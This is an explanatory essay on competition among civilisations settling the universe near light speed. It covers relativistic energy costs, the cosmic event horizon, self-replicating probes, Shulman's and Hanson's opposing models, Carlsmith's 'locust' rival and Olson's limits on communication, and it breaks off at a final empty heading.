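# Space settlement near the speed of light: how much territory a slower expander would lose

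## The question, and the physics needed to follow it

Physicists, economists and futures researchers have modelled how an advanced civilisation might spread from its home planet to other stars, and then to other galaxies. Nobody has sent a craft to another star, so the work is almost all theoretical and combines known physics with assumptions about what mature engineering could do. Part of it is about competition for territory. If several groups set out to settle the same empty space, all travelling close to the speed of light, does it matter what each group values, and how much territory does a slightly slower group lose?

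An expander is a civilisation, or a group within one, that sends out craft to settle as many stars and galaxies as it can. Suppose two expanders start from neighbouring stars at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. One is a pure expander, which values only further expansion, so a settled star is useful to it only as a base for the next launch. The other is a value-burdened expander, which wants to spread just as far but also wants the places it settles to hold large numbers of people living good lives. This second aim may slow it down, because its craft carry extra instructions or equipment, or because it declines to consume a whole planetary system for a slightly faster launch. The speed gap, ε, is the fraction by which it is slower. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it covers 999,999 light-years while the pure expander covers a million. How much of the universe does each end up with?

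The worry behind the example is that competition rewards power, which is not the same as goodness. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, argues that if giving up something good for power always improves the odds of winning, long competition may eliminate leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps even consciousness. The hardest case in the talk is a competitor with "locust-like" values, who cares only about growing and consuming and so would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Two rivals who both want resources for some later use can agree to stop wasting them, but a locust has no reason to accept such a deal. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Carlsmith adds that the size of the problem depends on the physics of space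 settlement, but disclaims expertise in it.

### The speed limit and the price of approaching it

Nothing travels faster than light, which moves at about 300,000 kilometres per second, written c. A craft with mass can come as near to c as its builders can afford but can never reach it. The Lorentz factor measures how near it has come:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the craft's speed. The factor is 1 at rest and stays close to 1 for a long way up the scale: it is about 1.15 at half the speed of light, 1.67 at 0.8c and 7.1 at 0.99c. Beyond that it climbs without limit.

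The factor γ matters because it determines how much energy a launch needs. Accelerating a mass m takes (γ − 1)mc², and Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses this expression to work out what competing groups have enough energy to launch. For one kilogram, mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so accelerating a kilogram to 0.99c takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Humanity uses that much energy in roughly thirteen hours, at the rate of 12 trillion watts given by Ord (2021) in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The table gives the energy needed for the same kilogram at higher speeds, and how far behind a light ray it would arrive after a trip of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of space for now.

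| Speed | γ | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Arrival after light (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 billion |
| 0.8c | 1.67 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ | 250 million |
| 0.99c | 7.1 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |
| 0.999c | 22.4 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 100,000 |
| 0.999999c | 707 | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000 |

On a journey of a billion light-years, going from 0.8c to 0.99c multiplies the energy needed by nine and saves about 240 million years. Going from 0.99c to 0.999999c multiplies the energy again by more than a hundred but saves only ten million years, about 1% of the travel time. Close to c, reducing the gap between the expander's speed and c a hundredfold takes about ten times the energy. An expander already at 0.99c can shorten its flight by at most 1%, however much energy it uses.

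Besides the extra energy a faster craft needs, Ord points out that the force of a collision with a dust grain rises with the Lorentz factor, and that the craft is much harder to stop at the far end. One benefit is that clocks aboard the craft run slow by the same factor, so its machinery has less time to decay. At 0.99c, crossing a billion light-years takes a little over a billion years by the clocks of the galaxies it passes, but about 142 million by its own. The slower clocks don't help the craft arrive first, because the order of arrival depends on the destination's clock.

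A slightly faster craft can leave later and still arrive first. Sandberg gives the condition for a craft that leaves d years later and flies at v₂ instead of v₁ over a distance L: L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d. Over a billion light-years at nearly the speed of light, flying one part in a billion faster saves about one year, and flying one part in a million faster saves about a thousand. If a value-burdened expander launched a thousand years before a rival that was one part in a million faster, the rival would catch up only at the end of the trip.

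### Expanding space and the edge of the reachable region

Space is expanding, so distant galaxies recede from one another like marks on a stretching rubber band, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis 2026) derives this proportionality from the assumption that the universe is on average the same everywhere and in every direction. The scale factor, a(t), is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. So a = 1 now, and when a = 2 two distant galaxies will be twice as far apart as they are now. Gravity keeps planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies from stretching along with the space between them. The Milky Way and the 54 other members of its Local Group will stay together, so the expansion of space matters only to an expander that wants to go beyond the Local Group.

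In the standard cosmological model, dark energy makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Its density stays the same as space grows, while matter thins out, so a(t) approaches exponential growth, with lengths doubling about every 12 billion years according to Ord.

Because ordinary distances keep changing, it helps to use comoving distance, the distance between two points divided by the scale factor, a. This measures distance on a grid that stretches with the universe, so galaxies stay roughly in place. A galaxy at a comoving distance of one billion light-years is that far away today. When a = 2, it will be two billion light-years away, but its comoving distance will still be one billion.

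Now follow a light ray across the grid. In a short time dt it covers a distance c dt, but on the comoving grid that counts only as c dt/a(t), since each square of the grid has grown by the factor a(t). When space has doubled in size, a year of flight gains half a light-year of grid. Adding up all the steps from now into the endless future gives the greatest comoving distance that anything leaving today can ever cover:

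R = ∫ c dt/a(t), from now to infinity

The sum is finite because the expansion accelerates. Suppose, for simplicity, that distances already doubled every 12 billion years, as they will in the long run. Light would gain about 8.7 billion light-years of grid in the first 12 billion years, then half as much in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total would never pass 17.3 billion light-years. The true figure is slightly lower because space is currently growing at a slightly faster proportional rate than it will in the long run. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, evaluates the full integral at about 16.6 billion light-years, and Ord gets 16.5 billion. If the expansion were slowing down, as it would in a universe containing only matter, the sum would grow without limit and there would be no edge.

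The reachable region of a starting point is the sphere of radius R around it, and the sphere's surface is the cosmic event horizon. Ord estimates that Earth's reachable region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

People often confuse the reachable region with the observable universe, which is much larger, with a radius of about 46.4 billion light-years. The observable universe contains everything whose light, or whose earliest matter's light, has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers could in principle observe today lie inside the reachable region. We can see the rest only by light that left them long ago, and no craft or signal sent now will ever reach them. According to Davis, galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 (their light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength on the way here) are now crossing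 the horizon.

Galaxies begin to recede faster than light at about 14.4 billion light-years, which is closer than the edge. Ord finds the two distances confused even in professional writing. A craft sent to a galaxy somewhat beyond 14.4 billion light-years can still arrive, because the expansion of space also carries the craft along, so its distance from home can grow faster than the speed of light.

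An expander that advances at a steady speed v relative to the galaxies around it reaches a final distance of v/c times R, so one moving at 0.99c would stop about 166 million light-years short of the light-speed limit. A coasting craft gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes as space expands, so to keep a steady speed, it or a successor has to stop somewhere and accelerate again. By this rule, with a speed gap of one part in a million and no interference from rivals, the value-burdened expander in the example would fall about 16,600 light-years short of the pure expander's final radius, a fraction of the width of the Milky Way.

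Most of the settlement would happen while stars are still shining. Ord calculates that an expander travelling at light speed, or at any constant fraction of it, reaches half of all the galaxies it ever will within 30 billion years, and 99% within 100 billion.

### Craft that build their successors

Equipping expeditions to twenty billion galaxies would be impossible if each one had to carry everything it needed, so the models assume self-replicating probes. Such a probe builds copies of itself, and whatever other machinery its makers want, from material at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe the sequence. The probe brakes as it enters the target galaxy and lands on an asteroid or planet. It collects starlight, digs up raw material and builds factories. The factories then build a launch system and more probes, which leave for further targets.

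The required mass of the working part is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg take their upper figure from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas, with a 500-ton replicator that would take 500 years to copy itself using conservative technology. Their own working figure is 30 grams. They defend it by pointing out that an acorn of about a gram contains all the machinery needed to grow a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They acknowledge that an acorn starts out in soil and air rather than on an asteroid, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The instructions are a lesser problem, because DNA stores nearly 10²¹ bits per gram, enough for any plausible set of blueprints. Olson notes that an expander could send the information needed to reconstruct bodies or minds at the destination without ever shipping a living person.

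If such probes work, the home system supplies energy and materials only for the first launches. Each later launch uses the star and planets of the place it leaves from. Even if every settled galaxy sent out just two successful probes and then stopped, 34 rounds would be enough to settle 20 billion galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg think two or three rounds would cover every reachable star. A probe mostly coasts between galaxies, so reaching a distant target takes little more energy than reaching a near one, and it makes sense to launch directly at a great many distant targets.

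### Where the two main views part

One view is that every serious expander would travel at almost the same speed, because nothing outruns light and very fast probes seem to require few resources. An expander that also cared about other things would then lose very little territory. The opposing view is that a long enough race selects for whoever sustains the highest average speed, so the frontier, the moving outer edge of the settled region, ends up with those who sacrifice everything else to speed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) develops this second view as an economic model.

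Both sides accept the light-speed limit but disagree about what extra resources can achieve below it. Sandberg argues that once probes reach the practical speed ceiling set by dust, radiation and braking, neither competitor has an advantage. Hanson's average speed also counts the time colonists spend at each stop, so competitors can gain or lose ground there too. The number of stops is also disputed. Selection needs many generations in which faster variants can appear and pull ahead, and Sandberg observes that Hanson's model has them because its hops are short, whereas direct flights to distant galaxies involve only a few. Another question is how much territory a given speed gap loses the slower expander when a faster rival is present, since the rival can take the ground ahead as well as reach a little further.

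The argument depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, because otherwise there would be no finite edge to limit how far a lead can grow. The standard cosmological model predicts that it will, and Ord notes that the number of reachable galaxies also stays finite in some models where dark energy is not constant. The second is first-arrival ownership, meaning that whoever lands first at a star or galaxy keeps it. Hanson and Sandberg both assume this. Sandberg argues that a defender could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a net loss. Carlsmith has heard people say confidently that defence would win in space warfare, but does not share their confidence. If attackers could take settled galaxies, arriving first would matter much less.

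## The case that caring about other things costs almost no ground

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a value-burdened expander would settle the universe almost exactly as fast as a pure one, because it can pursue its two aims one after the other. It first expands at close to top speed, doing at each stop what the pure expander would do. It starts filling galaxies with people living good lives only after its probes have reached the most distant ones within range. If the two expanders end up with equal shares, the outcome could be half as good as if the value-burdened one had taken everything, rather than the near-total loss that others feared.

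### What a set of goals weighs

The plan works only if the second aim slows the probe very little. A self-replicating probe has to navigate, mine, refine and build without help, so Shulman expects it to carry an AI system, astronomical records and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data. Instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion, or about a gigabyte for every exabyte. Because most of the craft is propulsion, shielding and machinery rather than data, Shulman supposes that the extra instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. He offers both fractions as illustrations and doesn't derive them. Over 10 billion light-years, a probe slowed by one part in a trillion would fall 0.01 light-year behind, a distance light covers in less than four days.

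The trillionth survives a rough check. Suppose both expanders spend the same energy on each probe. The launch energy is (γ − 1)mc², so a slightly heavier probe ends up with a slightly lower γ. If the extra mass is a small fraction δ of the total, the speed gap comes to

ε ≈ δ / (γ(γ + 1))

If storing goals increases a probe's mass by a fraction δ and the launch energy stays the same, its speed falls by a fraction of about δ/2 at low speeds and δ/57 at 0.99c, so extra mass matters less near the speed of light. Olson estimates that present-day DNA storage holds hundreds of petabytes per gram. At 200 petabytes per gram, a gigabyte describing the goals would weigh five billionths of a gram. Adding that to the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg assume would slow it by about three parts in a trillion at 0.99c. The expander could also close this gap by using slightly more energy. If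 collecting the launch energy takes a year, collecting the extra would take about five thousandths of a second.

A gigabyte may not be enough to specify the goals. One reader commented on Shulman's essay that rich, happy lives are probably harder to specify than some simpler form of pleasure, and would therefore take more data. A petabyte, a million times as much, would raise the gap on the same small probe to about three parts in a million. On a 500-ton replicator, the effect of even a petabyte would be negligible.

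### Luck, distance and copying errors

Shulman next compares the four-day gap with random delays. Uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae would easily delay one probe or another by more than that. Each expander would then have a nearly equal chance of reaching a given galaxy first. This reasoning covers only very small gaps, because independent random delays partly cancel out. Their total grows with the square root of the number of stops, while the delay from a fixed speed gap adds up in full.

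Shulman accepts that in an endless universe, even a tiny speed disadvantage would eventually leave the slower expander with almost none of the territory. He imagines two expanders starting 10 light-years apart, with a speed gap of one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, the faster one has gained a thousandth of their initial separation. After a trillion trillion light-years, it would have enclosed its rival and taken nearly everything, though the slower one might keep much of a sphere billions of light-years across. But the faster expander must travel 10 trillion light-years to gain even 10 light-years on its rival, and Ord puts the radius of the reachable region at 16.5 billion light-years, about 600 times less than that. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic, but the speed gap of one part in a trillion is only illustrative.

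Another danger is that an expander's goals change on the way. Living things make copying errors in every generation, and an error that made a lineage spread faster would tend to take over. Shulman replies that machines can compare duplicate copies of their data and repair the differences, which makes such changes far rarer than in biology.

Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, and the probe repairs its copies daily by majority vote. With three copies, a gigabyte of goals would pick up about one uncorrected error in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one error in that time falls to about 3 in 100 billion. The goals make up a billionth of the data, so five copies would take up only five billionths. The probe needs power and working electronics throughout the flight, and the errors must be independent of one another. Voting protects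 only the text of the goals, so if the system that reads them has a flaw, every copy of the probe will misread them in the same way.

### When racing stops paying

Under Shulman's plan, the value-burdened expander does burn some of the commons, meaning that it uses up resources in the race that it would rather have kept. His examples of burning the commons are extreme, and their numbers are only illustrative. An expander might take apart whole planetary systems to build many-stage rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with the frontier, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that makes the leading probes a trillionth faster for a while. Where burning resources this way noticeably increased speed, the value-burdened expander would at first do the same, because it would end up with more to use.

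The reason to burn galaxies weakens as empty territory runs out. For an expander that counts all galaxies as equally useful, a galaxy is worth burning if doing so gains more than one other galaxy on average. While Ord's 20 billion galaxies are still unclaimed, burning one has to raise the expander's expected share of the rest by more than one part in 20 billion. When a hundred are left, it has to raise that share by more than 1%, and burning the last one gains nothing. Since volume grows as the cube of the radius, half of all reachable galaxies lie in the outermost fifth of the radius. An expander reaches these late, when there is little left to race for, so it can keep most of them intact.

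A pure expander has no such stopping point, so it would keep burning resources to the end and might be slightly faster over the last stretch. Shulman doesn't estimate that advantage, but it applies only where few galaxies remain to claim.

### Patience

Shulman's essay was a response to Hanson's 1998 model of the race. In a comment under the essay, Hanson agreed with much of it. He wrote that whoever controls a large part of the frontier at the start can end up with a large part of the unburned resources, but that they must first compete as hard as everyone else and use a site only after it has fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

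That answer seems right but incomplete. A machine doesn't get tired of waiting unless its makers build it that way. But the makers must be patient enough to agree on the design, and they must know how to give a machine a goal that it will still act on after billions of years of doing something else.

In his comment, Hanson also pointed to a less demanding option, from *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008). A colony that has launched its probes may have some resources left. If a few colonists give up on the frontier and stay to develop what remains, their lineage loses only a tiny fraction of its racing resources. Competition selects against this only weakly, so a lineage that does it now and then can stay near the front for a long time. If first arrivals keep their sites, as Hanson assumes, a group's share of a region long after the frontier has passed depends on how much of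 the frontier it made up and how often it left people behind. A group that made up a tenth of the frontier and left settlers at every stop would start with twenty times as many settled sites as a group that made up half of it but left settlers at one stop in a hundred. However, the settlers would inherit only slow-yielding material, because the racers would already have taken whatever they could use quickly.

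Another reader asked why anyone would pay for probes that make strangers happy in distant galaxies, when probes that only multiply are easier to build. Shulman replied that the first launches require mobilising huge resources, and few people would support a project that only produced more probes. Probes that eventually do something else can provide their backers with protection against alien expanders, scientific information and, from nearby stars, material sent home over millions of years.

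### Copying a rival's strategy

The general form of Shulman's argument is now known by the title of a post, Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019). Christiano considered people competing with AI systems that don't share their goals. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Flexible influence means resources and power that the holder can later put to any use. The assumption applies just as well to two expanders. Both gather territory in the same way and differ only in what they do with it.

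The name comes from the mathematics of games. In the board game Hex, no strategy guarantees the second player a win. If one did, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra piece never hurts its owner. The settlement race needs a similar condition, because the value-burdened expander copies the pure one and does as well only if its additional aims never get in the way.

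The assumption concerns groups of similar size, so even if it is true, it implies only that competitors keep the shares they start with. An expander with 1% of the early probes can hope for about 1% of the galaxies.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, objected in the comments under Christiano's post that the assumption isn't a safe default. He argued that capturing as much influence as a rival may not give people what they want, for example if the timing of that influence matters. People also make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an assistant that defers to their mistakes will fall behind a rival that makes none. Christiano replied that he meant the assumption as a premise that other arguments could state openly. He shared some of Dai's worry and added that people might hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it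 seems like a good idea at the time.

They also differed over actors who care less about the distant future and so invest less in it. Christiano thought these actors would suffer a one-time loss of share, without changing how the competition worked afterwards. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still forfeit much of the value of the universe. The distinction between one-time and recurring losses also matters in a settlement race, where a late launch delays the expander by a fixed number of years, but a burden on every flight delays it more the further it goes.

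### What values might really add

The goal description is only one thing that could slow an expander down. In the 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and most of them correspond to something that would also slow it down.

| Burden | How it acts | When the expander pays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of goals | Extra mass | On every flight |
| Living passengers | Extra mass | On every flight that carries them |
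| Deliberation before launch | Later launch | Once |
| Safeguards against changes in goals | Extra mass, and later launches if inspections take time | On every flight and at every stop |
| Moral constraints | Refusal to spend, or to use some methods | Wherever a constraint rules out the fastest option |
| Unwillingness to consume stars | Refusal to spend | At every stop |

Carlsmith worries that good values may come with a special vulnerability, such as the need to protect frail biological humans. Carrying human bodies between galaxies would be a severe burden, but the expander could send minds as data instead. Olson cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes, give or take a factor of ten. At 200 terabytes per mind and the storage density used above, a gram holds a thousand minds. Adding one mind to a 30-gram probe at 0.99c would slow it by about six parts in ten million,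 which is small but hundreds of thousands of times Shulman's figure. Hanson mentions a lighter alternative, in which the probe lands first and the inhabitants follow as signals. This adds no mass to the probe, but it serves the expander's purpose only if the expander accepts that a person rebuilt from data is the passenger it wanted to send.

The ground lost to deliberation is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith notes that less reflective or less cautious competitors may gain an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. Over a billion light-years, a thousand years of debate before the first launch loses as much ground as a speed gap of one part in a million. Shulman's essay suggests that a civilisation could launch at once by instructing its probes to obey later orders instead of giving them a list of final goals. It could then keep thinking and send the orders behind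 the frontier. Before launch, it would still have to decide how the probes will behave on the way, whose orders they will accept, and whether launching them is a good idea at all.

Some competitors may not mind if their descendants' values drift, and Carlsmith points out that they avoid whatever time and resources others use to prevent it. Keeping duplicate data takes almost no resources. Inspecting each new generation of machines to see whether they act on the goals could take time, and would slow the expander more if it stopped more often. With three stops in 10 billion light-years, a year's inspection at each would lower the average speed by three parts in 10 billion. With a stop every ten light-years, the same inspection would lower it by about 9%, even if nothing else at the stop took any time. An expander that wants to preserve its values should therefore strongly prefer long direct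 flights, if its engineers can build probes that survive them.

Many familiar moral constraints, such as those against lying, cheating and stealing, would rarely handicap an expander in the race for empty galaxies, because there is nobody there to lie to or steal from. They would matter more in dealings between expanders, and at home before the launch. A constraint against causing suffering could apply even in empty space. A reader of Shulman's essay asked whether the probes themselves might be conscious, and whether each one that ran out of energy would suffer something like starvation. An expander that refused to risk this might have to use a slower or heavier design. Shulman replied that probes consist mainly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, which leaves relatively little room for computation. He expected even the worst case inside them to matter less than the lives that the expander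 would later create with far greater resources. He was comparing totals, so his reply won't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong to create suffering as a means to later happiness.

Unwillingness to consume stars could lose an expander the most territory, because it limits the energy available at every stop. Shulman answers that the expander should burn what its rival burns while that still wins territory, and conserve afterwards. This suits an expander that regards stars as interchangeable, but not one that thinks a particular planet, or wild nature in general, is worth protecting for its own sake. Carlsmith remarks that the strategy-stealing assumption grew out of a broadly consequentialist tradition, which judges actions by their results, and its usual example is two maximisers who differ only in what they finally build. People with other kinds of values have more to lose by copying a rival.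 An expander could still make a few exceptions and lose little territory. Sparing the Solar System after the first launches, for example, gives up one star out of at least 10²¹.

Carlsmith also mentions that people may be easier to persuade of some values than of others. That could mean fewer people launch probes for the less persuasive values, but it wouldn't slow the probes.

These failures don't all favour the competitor with worse values. When a questioner at the talk pointed this out, Carlsmith conceded that he had been free to choose any value system that would beat good values. A real rival may have constraints, vulnerable members and doubts of its own. The hardest opponent is still one that loves growth for its own sake and has none of these burdens, but how well it would compete doesn't settle whether it would ever exist.

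### Orders that arrive and reports that don't

Several of these replies rely on sending instructions or passengers after the probe. Olson has worked out how much communication an expanding civilisation can have, treating the radius of the reachable region, about 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. A probe that flies to a comoving distance R at an average speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light, uses up R/v of the budget, because that is how far light could have gone in the meantime. Each message between the new colony and home then uses up another R. If the colony sends the first message and exactly n messages can pass back and forth in turn before the budget runs out, then

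R/v + nR = R_max, so R = vR_max / (1 + vn)

If a civilisation expands at close to the speed of light, a colony can report home only if it is within 8.3 billion light-years, half the final radius. That sphere contains one eighth of the final volume, and colonies in the rest can never send a signal home. Only colonies within about 5.5 billion light-years, less than 4% of the volume, can report and also get a reply. A slower civilisation can stay in touch with a larger share of a smaller territory. At about 0.26c, half of its colonies can report home, but its entire territory is under 2% of what it could have reached near the speed of light.

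Many more messages could pass between the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. Olson calculates that the number is about 2,770 for NGC 300, which is 6 million light-years away and is the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, it is around 70.

The same geometry lets orders travel outward much further than reports can travel back. A message that leaves home together with a probe stays ahead of it to the edge. A message that leaves a year after a 0.99c probe overtakes it 99 years later, though with a 0.999999c probe this takes about a million years. People at home could also deliberate for a very long time, since with Olson's cosmological figures half of the reachable galaxies stay within range of new orders for about 4 billion years. Orders sent near the deadline would arrive extremely late, however, because the expansion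 of space stretches any delay. If two messages leave home a million years apart and space grows tenfold while they travel, they arrive ten million years apart.

So Shulman's alternative of obeying later orders is physically possible, and it removes most of the pressure to finish deliberating before launch. But no message from seven eighths of the territory can ever reach home. People at home will never learn whether the probe arrived, what it found, whether a rival was there first, or whether the machines still accept their authority, and they can't answer the probe's questions. The probe therefore has to carry most of its goals from the start, including rules for recognising a genuine order, interpreting it in conditions that nobody at home foresaw, and acting sensibly if no order comes. This takes more than a one-line instruction to wait for orders, though it could still be a small part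 of an exabyte.

The communication limit also affects which expanders have any reason to go that far. Olson discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligence concerned only with its home planet would gather distant resources to build computers and defences. Olson points out that such an expander gains nothing from places too far away for anything to return, so it would presumably stop before reaching them. A value-burdened expander whose other aim concerned only its home would therefore give up most of the reachable universe, regardless of how much its probes weighed. One that cared about distant lives for their own sake would continue, but it would have to keep the same goals for billions of years in galaxies that cannot send anything back. Expansion can continue without that consistency. Olson observes that it goes on however much the values change, as long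 as the settlers of each galaxy find some reason of their own to settle the next.

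## The case that the frontier selects for those who sacrifice everything to speed

Hanson's 1998 model was an attempt to work out whose values would end up at the front if expansion continued however much the settlers' values changed. He built it to help the search for extraterrestrial life, because astronomers had mostly relied on intuition about how advanced civilisations behave. Carl Sagan and William Newman, for example, argued that only societies that had given up aggression would last long enough to settle the galaxy, and assumed that their populations would not grow. Hanson wanted to derive the behaviour from competition instead.

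### Landing, growing and launching

In the model, a self-replicating probe lands at a site such as a star and builds up a colony, which then launches more probes toward sites further out. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first keeps the site, because he sees no easy way to enforce a claim to an empty star against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same in every colony. For selection to work, the colonists' values must differ or be able to change, and each colony must be free to act on its own. The wave of settlement must also have travelled far enough for small differences in speed to separate the fast from the slow.

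Each colony chooses how far its probes fly before landing (the hop length, x), how much time passes between one landing and the next (the generation time, T), how fast the probes fly (v) and how well they withstand dust and radiation (their hardness, h). The flight takes x/v, so the colony has T − x/v left for growing before it launches. The number of daughter colonies it can expect is

G = R(T − x/v) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)]

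where R is the stock of resources it has built up by launch, C is the price of one probe, and A is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the trip. The frontier condition is then

maximise x/T over x, T, v and h, subject to G ≥ 1

The ratio x/T is the average speed of a lineage, counting the time it spends at each stop. The constraint G ≥ 1 means that each colony leaves at least one surviving daughter colony on average. Without this, the lineage would die out.

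At the front, G falls to exactly 1. If colonies there left two surviving daughters each, a colony could launch a little earlier, with fewer probes, and still leave more than one. Its descendants would multiply and pull ahead, and the others would no longer be at the front. A colony that uses its surplus for comfort or art also falls behind, because a rival can always use an equal surplus to expand faster. This process continues until no surplus remains and each colony leaves just one surviving daughter.

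This example uses invented numbers. Probes fly at half the speed of light, and only a tenth survive each five light-years of travel. A colony has the resources to launch 10 probes after 15 years, 100 after 20, 400 after 30 and 10,000 after 60. Its growth slows because it uses the best material first.

| Hop (light-years) | Probes needed for one survivor | Years at the site | Years in flight | Average speed |
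|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0.20c |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.25c |
| 20 | 10,000 | 60 | 40 | 0.20c |

Of these options, the ten-light-year hop is the fastest. A colony that made the same hop but waited 30 years would launch 400 probes and leave four daughters instead of one, but its lineage would advance at only 0.20c and be 1,000 years behind after 1,000 light-years. A colony that launched after 15 years would leave a tenth of a daughter on average, so its lineage would soon disappear. If a colony spent half its wealth on something other than the race, it would need about 25 years before it could launch the hundred probes, and its lineage would average 0.22c.

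Hanson's colonists would also put far more resources into tougher probes. If better shielding halved the death rate per light-year in the example, the colony would need 10 probes instead of 100, so it could put up to ten times the resources into each. Hanson finds that when the risk per light-year is constant, even a frontier colony should wait to launch until its growth has begun to slow. He suggests that colonists who thought this way wouldn't leave the Solar System in earnest while economic growth was still speeding up.

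### Behind the front

Luck varies, so most lineages eventually fall behind the front. Their probes then find many of the good sites occupied. In Hanson's model, the colonies respond by staying longer at each stop and, if they can't change the hardness of their probes, by sending more probes at lower speeds, which puts them further behind. If they still have their ancestors' preferences, they take only material that supports fast growth and leave as soon as they can.

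Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks standing. Capturing most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to interest settlers racing outward. Some sites never receive a colony. Hanson concludes that a wave of alien settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left it looking as empty and unused as it does now.

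The racers in this model don't consume everything, so a slower group could follow and live on whatever grew too slowly for them. Hanson allows for such a second wave, which might set out from the same origin or begin with racers whose values had changed. If it started from the same place and moved at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. Hanson says that neglecting these slower waves is perhaps the paper's most serious gap.

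In "Staying Behind", a section of his 2008 chapter on the hardscrapple frontier, Hanson moves further towards the opposite view. He thinks some lineages will probably leave a few settlers behind. Settlers at even a few rare sites could spread to the deserted ones nearby and fill a region that would contain little except failed probes and abandoned colonies if every colonist chased the front.

In the invented example, a colony that kept back a thousandth of its wealth would launch its hundred probes less than three days late. Its lineage would need about 5,500 hops, or 55,000 light-years, to fall one generation behind, so selection against keeping that wealth back would be weak. Hanson infers that the habits of those who stay could be almost arbitrary, because selection has hardly acted on them. That helps Shulman's case, since harsh selection at the front need not determine what happens in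 the much larger volume behind it. But it doesn't guarantee that the settlers will have good values, and a lineage of pure expanders would have no reason to leave any settlers behind.

### A competitor that wants to burn

Hanson's colonists race because anyone who slows down disappears from the front, and they may well wish they could stop. Carlsmith's "locust", which burns each galaxy to reach the next slightly faster, has no such wish. It has no other use for a galaxy, so it keeps burning them even when each one burned gains it less than one more galaxy. An expander that wants galaxies for other purposes can match the locust at that point only by destroying what it came for.

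Carlsmith separates this from waste that all parties would agree to avoid. For example, two expanders might both want galaxies for later use and get 100 each if neither burned any. By burning 10, one can go slightly faster and take 20 from the other. If both do it, their speeds match again and each ends up with 90 usable galaxies. If only one does, it ends up with 110 and the other with 80. Each is better off burning, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a binding agreement that left them with 100 each. Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced civilisations could avoid many such conflicts through credible commitments.

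Suppose one of them is instead a pure expander, which counts every galaxy it reaches, burned or not. It gains nothing from mutual restraint, because it reaches 100 galaxies whether both sides hold back or both burn. If it enjoys the burning itself, as Carlsmith supposes, it loses by restraint. The value-burdened expander can burn 10 galaxies to keep pace and end up with 90, or refuse and end up with 80. With these numbers it loses a tenth or a fifth of its territory, rather than nearly everything. The real loss would depend on how much speed burning a galaxy adds.

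In this example, the value-burdened expander could still offer five galaxies in return for a promise not to race. It would keep 95 usable galaxies instead of 90, and the pure expander would reach 105 instead of 100. A rival that burned only to gain territory should accept if each side could hold the other to the deal, but one that wanted the burning for its own sake might not. Carlsmith's claim that nobody can negotiate with locusts therefore depends on which kind of rival the locusts are.

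Even willing parties would have to agree on terms before they leave. Sandberg points out that nobody can enforce coordination across very large distances, so leaving with bad rules, or none, could lead to major waste later. If a competitor won't agree to anything, Carlsmith sees little alternative to stopping it from arising or growing powerful. That might mean banning the creation of minds with such values or limiting who may settle space. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because an authority strong enough to do it could become tyrannical or end all growth and discovery.

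A ban on full locusts would not be enough either. Carlsmith describes a steady pull toward them, since anyone who comes to value growth for its own sake may gain a small advantage over those who value it only as a means. Hanson's frontier could produce pure expanders this way without anyone intending to create them.

Neither Carlsmith nor Hanson assumes the winners' lives would be worthless. Carlsmith notes that the winners would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and that consciousness might come with any sufficiently capable mind. Hanson thinks hard-pressed frontier colonists could still find value and happiness, and he expects an intense race to favour close cooperation among groups that follow the same path outward. Carlsmith still thinks a very bad outcome from unrestrained competition is plausible enough that we shouldn't simply let it run.

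### How many generations the race allows

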